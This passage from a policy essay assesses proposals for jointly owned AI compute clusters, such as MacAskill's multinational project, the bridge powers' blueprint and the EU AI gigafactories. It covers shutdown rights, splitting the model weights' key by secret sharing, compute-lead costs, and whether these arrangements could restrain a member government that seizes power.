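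I think the best argument for owning the cluster jointly is that a successful ban leaves one organisation as the only lawful developer of the most capable AI, and somebody has to control it. A purely American monopoly would have fewer internal checks than one in which five other founders had to approve each deployment. Belfield's project would restrain the monopoly less, because he expects the United States to make the decisions and merely notify or consult its allies. They could object or withdraw, but withdrawal is a weak threat for an ally that can't buy the newest chips on its own.

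Gathering the work in one place could also make it easier to watch. Sastry and colleagues suggest that securing one large developer may cost less than securing several. Belfield adds that partners in a joint project would have to tell each other when a run was starting, how long it would last and how much compute it would use, so a secret run inside the project would be difficult. If the partners raised their contributions step by step, each would also have less money left for a hidden project of similar size. This last point is weak for the richest members, because several American companies could pay for a second 300,000-chip cluster without cutting much else.

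Concentrating compute in a shared cluster simplifies inspection only if nobody else keeps large clusters. MacAskill's draft would still let companies train models below the threshold and run finished models at any scale, on the same kinds of chips. Inspectors would have to check those companies' sites for secret training above the threshold. This would take most of their effort, since the shared cluster would be easy to watch.

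### What governments had accepted by late 2026

Governments had agreed to very little of this. No government is publicly known to have promised to keep its large training runs inside a joint project, and none of the nine countries on MacAskill's list had adopted his plan. The closest thing they had to a common institution was the network of AI safety institutes that Belfield describes, which ten countries and the EU had joined by 2024 to test models. Testing models gave the network no control over who could train them, and Taiwan was not a member. A 2023 US order had required companies to report very large training runs and clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

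Chip controls had gone further, but the American ones depended mostly on a customer's nationality, whereas Belfield's agreement would depend on how the customer's government regulates AI. The Trump administration had also withdrawn the Diffusion Rule, the broadest attempt at worldwide licensing.

A government that is still deciding how many chips to sell China, its main rival, is a long way from reserving the newest chips for a project it shares with its allies. MacAskill hopes that some event will suddenly change political opinion, and that a worked-out plan will be ready when it does.

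## What can a shared cluster restrain while outside compute remains available?

Unless governments promise to do all their large training runs inside a joint project, any member can rent or build compute elsewhere. The consortium still controls its own machines and the models its members train on them. If those models are much better than anyone else's, members have a reason to stay. States that now depend on American companies can also use a shared cluster as an alternative, even if it puts no limits on them.

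### Shared shutdown rights

MacAskill's plan puts half of the project's data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and gives the leaders of all nine founding countries access to kill switches. According to his note for Forethought, the switches guard against American defection, for example if the United States took full control of the data centres after the project had created AGI. The other founders could then shut down the machines in the American data centres, even though they could not retake the buildings.

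A remote off switch is easy to defeat, because whoever holds the building can cut the cable that carries the shutdown order. A better design uses chip certificates that expire every few days, so the machines stop unless the founders renew them. A government with months of physical access might still find a way around this, especially if one of its own companies designed the chips.

The founders would also have to decide how many of them it takes to stop the cluster. If any one can, an American seizure succeeds only if all eight others do nothing. But a government could then stop everyone's work over a quarrel about money, and a hacker would need to break into only one government's system. Suppose each founder has a 2% chance a year of causing a mistaken or malicious shutdown. With nine founders, the chance of at least one is

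1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17%

If three founders had to act together and their mistakes were independent, the chance would fall to about 0.06%. But then three governments would have to agree quickly that an ally was seizing the project.

After a shutdown, the United States would still have its companies' data centres, several of which are as large as anything the project is likely to own at first.

### Dividing the weights

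MacAskill would also encrypt the model weights and distribute the parts among the founders, "if technically feasible", so that nobody could read them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. In practice, the project would encrypt the weights once and divide only the key, using a mathematically reliable method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

For two holders out of three, the method uses a straight line. Let the key be 7 and pick a random slope, say 4. The line f(x) = 7 + 4x gives the holders the values 11, 15 and 19 at x = 1, 2 and 3. Any two holders can draw the line and follow it back to x = 0, where they find the 7. One holder alone has a single point, and lines through that point can reach zero at any value. For six founders out of nine, the line becomes a curve with five random coefficients:

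f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Founder 1 receives f(1), founder 2 receives f(2), and so on. Six of these values determine the curve and therefore the key s, but five reveal nothing about s, provided the project does the arithmetic modulo a large prime.

The United States would therefore need five other founders to unlock the model, and any four founders could block it by refusing. Six of the eight allies could also unlock the model without American consent, although the United States would have paid for more than half of it. The United States would probably ask for a rule that every unlocking also requires the American share. Such a rule would be easy to design, but it would give the United States a veto that no other founder has.

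MacAskill's condition about feasibility matters most when the model is in use, because a chip needs the decrypted weights to run it. Once the founders approve deployment, working copies sit in the memory of thousands of chips, half of them on American soil, where a government controlling the building could try to copy them. Chips that encrypt their own memory would make this harder. The weights are similarly exposed during training. Dividing the key therefore protects a stored model much better than one being trained or run. The project would be safer if it trained its most dangerous models outside its strongest member's territory.

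A member that fails to get the joint model's weights could still imitate the model. Under MacAskill's plan, the project hires one or more companies to build the AI, and his examples (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) are all American-owned. Their engineers would know how they had trained the joint model and could train a similar one elsewhere. A member could also collect the joint model's answers and train a smaller model to imitate them, which is a common technique.

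So the two safeguards stop one member from seizing the joint model and using it immediately. They delay that member by the time it takes to make a replacement. If the joint model is no larger than the best private ones, the delay might be the 55 days used in the earlier arithmetic, or there might be no delay if an American company already has an equally good model. If the joint model took ten times as much compute to train, the same machines would need about 18 months to replace it.

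### A lead of three to ten times

If the project's training runs were three or ten times larger than anyone else's, as MacAskill wants, membership would be valuable even if chips were widely available to rent, because nobody could rent comparable compute. The table shows the cost, using the earlier assumptions about chips and prices and assuming a rival's run of 5×10²⁷ FLOP, the size the trend implies for about the end of 2026.

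| | Rival's run | 3 times larger | 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-hours | 4 billion | 12 billion | 40 billion |
| H100s needed to finish in 55 days | 3 million | 9 million | 30 million |
| H100s needed to finish in six months | 0.9 million | 2.7 million | 9 million |
| Rent at $1.95 an hour | $8 billion | $23 billion | $77 billion |
| Cost of building the six-month cluster | $45 billion | $136 billion | $450 billion |

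A group of rich governments could do the threefold run, and a few of the sites that companies plan for 2028 would be big enough to hold it. To finish in 55 days, the tenfold run would need 30 million linked H100s, nearly every AI chip sold by mid-2026. Buying that many chips would make outside compute scarce even without a ban.

Forecasts of training costs differ so much that it is hard to say how much governments would have to spend. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and says governments might find it hard to put that much, let alone $10 trillion, into one project. Abecassis and colleagues project $6.6 billion for the leading run in 2028, which would grow to about $38 billion in 2030 at their rate of 2.4 times a year. They also cite Belfield's range of $10–100 billion for 2030. MacAskill's figure is closer to a forecast they quote from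 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, but Aschenbrenner's is for a whole cluster, which can train many models. Even on Abecassis and colleagues' projection, a tenfold lead in 2030 would cost about $380 billion for a single run.

The lead would also shrink quickly. At fivefold growth, rivals would match it within the 8 or 17 months estimated earlier. Sieker (2025), in *Built for Purpose?*, a policy brief on the EU's plans for AI data centres, reports a slightly slower rate of 4.4-fold a year since 2010 for the compute behind state-of-the-art models. If rivals keep to that pace and the project trains one large model and then stands still, its lead after *t* years is the original lead divided by 4.4ᵗ:

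| Months since the project's run | Threefold lead | Tenfold lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 18 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The slower rate gives the project only a month or two more. By the same table, if governments plan a cluster for a run ten times larger than today's and take 18 months to build it, rivals will have almost caught up by the time it opens.

Taking over existing developers would be faster than building. By estimates for the end of 2025, a merged OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would have had about 4.5 times the compute of Meta's laboratory, the largest one left outside. Adding Meta would have given the project nine times as much as SpaceXAI. A tenfold lead over private rivals would therefore require merging nearly the whole American industry, which the US government would have to agree to. The project could manage with a smaller lead if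 it put an unusually large share of its chips into a single training run, but that would leave fewer for experiments.

More compute doesn't guarantee a better model, either. Abecassis and colleagues say Meta appears to have struggled to reach the frontier despite abundant compute, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. They also say the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral built models that came fairly close to the frontier for less money. A member comparing the joint model with a rented alternative will care about what each can do, and a threefold lead in FLOP might make little visible difference.

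If the project can keep its lead, though, members would have to keep coming back for new models, as reactor owners do for fuel. A project that produces a clearly better model every year and keeps the weights could attach conditions to the use of each one. Its compute would have to grow at least as fast as everyone else's, and members would have to accept never holding a copy of the weights.

### The bridge powers' plan

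The mid-sized states that Abecassis and colleagues call bridge powers would want the opposite. In a blueprint published in November 2025, the group argues that a state relying on American or Chinese AI is exposed to data theft, degraded service or a complete cut-off, while a state that avoids foreign AI falls behind economically and militarily. Open models are only a partial answer, because their makers may stop releasing them for security reasons, and separate national efforts would duplicate spending and still lag. The group concludes that only a partnership gets members to the frontier at a bearable cost while leaving them in control.

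Pooling makes good economic sense. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so members can split the cost. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter article on the same plan, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies.

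The blueprint's compute would come from Germany's Jupiter and five of the planned EU gigafactories, which together would have about 524,000 H100e if their chips are about as fast as H100s. If the six sites could be linked into one system, they could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about a month, or one of 5×10²⁷ FLOP in ten and a half months. According to the blueprint, distributed training should allow some of this, but compute concentrated in one place will keep a performance advantage.

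The other resources are less certain. The authors found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The 87 include people who left those countries long ago, such as a Canadian at a laboratory in San Francisco. The partnership would have to persuade many of them to move, and the authors rely on good salaries, an inspiring purpose and a reputation for responsible work to attract them. The authors also propose that members share the cost of cleaning and labelling data.

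The authors claim only that pooled compute is "likely" to be sufficient for frontier models in the next few years, and that "significantly more investments are probably required" to keep up afterwards. They think matching American spending in the short term is neither feasible nor necessary, and hope to compensate by choosing better research directions. The plan also assumes continued access to advanced chips, mostly American ones. It depends mainly on better methods making up for a large gap in scale. DeepSeek's results give some support for this, but private laboratories can copy a new method quickly, and they have more chips to use it on.

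Any leverage the cluster provides would be over American suppliers. Suppose American models and clouds are worth 100 to a mid-sized state, and its best alternative is worth 40. It will accept American conditions that reduce that value by up to 60. If a share in a joint cluster raises its alternative to 75, it will accept a reduction of only 25. Urenco and Eurodif similarly gave a better alternative to European utilities that had bought enrichment from the United States. The partnership's proponents want this effect, and expect it to give members more weight in negotiations over AI rules even if the partnership never takes the lead.

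A cluster built on American chips gives its owners less independence than Urenco had, because Urenco had its own centrifuges. But a state that owns its cluster is still more independent than one that rents compute. A supplier can switch off a cloud account in a day, while a chip embargo would leave the state's own cluster running.

A partnership like this restrains its members very little. The blueprint has no rule against training elsewhere. It leaves the founders to decide whether to license the models to members, run them centrally or release them openly, and assumes licensing only for illustration. If each country runs its own copy, as the shorter article recommends, the other partners can't switch it off, and dividing the weights among them would defeat the purpose of having separate copies. The authors even count it as an advantage that members with different interests would struggle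 to agree to withhold the technology. Someone worried about dangerous models could reasonably see that as a drawback.

Whether the plan would make AI safer depends on how other developers react to one more competitor. Its authors expect a "race-to-the-top" in which others adopt responsible practices to attract scarce researchers. MacAskill instead lists such a project among the threats that could bring Washington into a shared project, since allies with their own programme could race faster, cut corners or sell model weights to China. The threat works only if the rival project would be dangerous, so the two views of its effects can't both be right.

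### Europe's AI gigafactories

The gigafactories the blueprint relies on are also the closest real example of AI clusters that several governments fund together. Their legal basis, Article 12b of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), caps the Union's contribution at 17% of the capital cost of a site's computing infrastructure. One or more participating states must at least match that contribution. A consortium of companies or public bodies pays the rest and all the running costs. Governments get computing time in proportion to what they pay.

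The regulation let the Union either pay for part of the hardware and own it for at least five years, or commit to buying computing time. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) chose the second. (EuroHPC JU is the partnership through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers.) It describes the public role as that of an "anchor customer", one whose large advance order makes it easier to finance a project. Through EuroHPC JU the governments would pay over five years, at a price agreed beforehand, and in the first round they would own none of the machine. Seven sites are planned in two sizes:

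| | Medium sites (four) | Large sites (three) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size at opening | 25,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| EU money per site for the opening phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site for the expansion | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Time for a run of Grok 4's size at opening | 22 months | 14 months |
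| Time after expansion | 7 months | 5.5 months |

At opening, the seven sites together would need only 220,000 H100e, fewer than Colossus 1 has alone. After expansion they would have at least 600,000, but the expansion depends on the next EU budget. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), the only firm EU commitment in July was around €1 billion, out of a headline investment of €30 billion. Eight months earlier, the blueprint had included more than €20 billion in EU commitments.

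The timetable has slipped too. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' July report *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Bids for the large sites are now due on 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Bids for the medium sites are due on 4 February 2027 because some governments had not finished their budget procedures, according to the notice for EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The winners have up to 18 months after signing to open, so the first sites may not operate until the second half of 2028. Eighteen member states have joined the purchase, but the Netherlands, a founder of Urenco, has not.

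It's also unclear who would fill these sites. Sieker found that only leading AI laboratories generate the heavy workloads the gigafactories were meant to attract. Of the 36 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by October 2025, American developers had made 28 and Mistral, Europe's only leading laboratory, had made two. He therefore thought it very unlikely that a European site could rely on one big laboratory, and recommended offering many smaller customers software and support as well as chips.

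The tender follows part of this advice. Governments will buy managed services, including ready-to-use models for public offices and small firms, as well as hours on bare chips. However, TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reports that Deutsche Telekom, which was considering a bid, was still wary of the economics.

Private investors would run the sites commercially, though some are close to governments. Spain's bidding group includes the national and Catalan governments alongside Banco Santander and Telefónica. In Italy, according to Key4biz's *Gigafactory AI, più che le città si candidano le partecipate di Stato*, the main candidates are state-owned or state-controlled companies, such as the postal group Poste Italiane and the arms maker Leonardo.

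### Do the gigafactory rules restrain a member?

Article 12b sets up a public governance body for each site, with representatives of the European Commission and of the states that fund it. Three things need the body's approval in advance:

- access for organisations from outside the EU that might raise concerns about its security or autonomy
- major changes in the site's ownership, control or finances
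- a significant change in its strategic purpose

These rules bind the operators and foreign customers. Each site must also screen its users, including users of any capacity that a hyperscaler rents there and resells. A hyperscaler that signs up as an anchor customer can otherwise run its part of the site independently, and the sovereignty conditions need not apply to the services it sells there. So an American cloud company could become the main tenant of a site intended to reduce dependence on American cloud companies, although the operator must plan to widen the customer base over time.

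Nothing in the article limits what a participating state may do with its own or rented compute. If anything, the regulation encourages states to have more of it, since they can channel EU recovery money into national AI systems and apply for an official seal that connects those systems to the European network. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies to the gigafactories and to developers elsewhere in the EU, so joining or leaving the scheme doesn't change a state's obligations under the Act.

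The rule on strategic purpose comes closest to restraining a government. If a host state wanted to turn a site over to its intelligence service, it would probably need the body's consent. Each site's agreement sets the body's voting rules, so the Commission may or may not have a veto. The Court of Justice of the EU can rule on disputes over that agreement, which is more than the minority partners in Eurodif had.

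Within the scheme, the penalty for ignoring the body would be small for a national government with a strong motive. A host could lose the EU's opening payments, which are €20 million a year for a medium site and €40 million for a large one, along with its chance at the expansion money. A serious quarrel with Brussels could cost the government far more through other EU funds and legal proceedings, but it would face those risks with or without a gigafactory.

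### If a member government seizes power

Suppose the leader of a member state loses an election, refuses to leave office and ignores the courts. Such a leader normally needs thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers to cooperate, and some will refuse. Capable AI could do part of their work, such as searching intercepted messages for opponents, writing propaganda or breaking into a broadcaster's computers. The leader would need a good model that obeys such orders and enough chips to run many copies of it.

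| What the leader needs | With shutdown rights and divided weights | Ways round |
|---|---|---|
| The joint model's weights | Hard to get from storage, because five other founders must agree | Copying them from machines in use on home soil |
| A model that follows illegal orders | Hard with the joint model, if its partners control how it behaves | Adapting an open model, or pressing a domestic AI company |
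| A newly trained model | No obstacle outside the cluster | Domestic or rented compute, if the state has either |
| Chips to run the copies | Partners can stop the cluster's own chips | Ordinary data centres |
| Time to act | Perhaps some delay | Preparing before the crisis |

The protection is strongest for the joint model. MacAskill's draft makes the limits on the AI's goals a major decision, and he suggests a rule against making the AI loyal to any one country or person. He also argues that coalitions are less likely to become authoritarian, because members fear one another and few leaders of democracies want to be dictators. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that at least six did would be about 1 in 16,000. The leaders wouldn't be entirely independent, since political movements cross borders and the United States could press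 its allies, but even a chance a hundred times higher would be well below the 10% chance for a single leader.

An American president would hardly need the joint model, because private companies would have others nearly as good. Whether those companies refused to provide them would matter more than anything the eight allies could do. The cluster would be a greater obstacle to a small state, which would have no comparable model of its own. But an open model several months old may be enough to monitor a small population, and a public research computer could run it. The joint cluster would obstruct the use of its best model but would not prevent the seizure.

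The obstacle is greatest if the government already relies on the joint model for its daily work. Partners who control access could then cut off its tax offices, its ministries and perhaps its police during the crisis. They might hesitate, because hospitals would lose the service too. Under the bridge powers' arrangement, each state runs its own copy, so its partners couldn't cut it off. Article 12b doesn't provide for a remote shutdown of a gigafactory either, but it requires each site's agreement to give the Union "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control", and negotiators could add a shutdown right to that agreement.

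Partners would also have to decide that a seizure of power was happening, while the leader insisted it was a lawful emergency. That decision could be slow, as the Urenco governments needed about two years to settle the conditions on one uranium contract. Permits that lapse unless the partners renew them would help, because the machines would stop even if the partners were still arguing. But a leader who had planned ahead would know when the permits expired and could move the work to other data centres before then.
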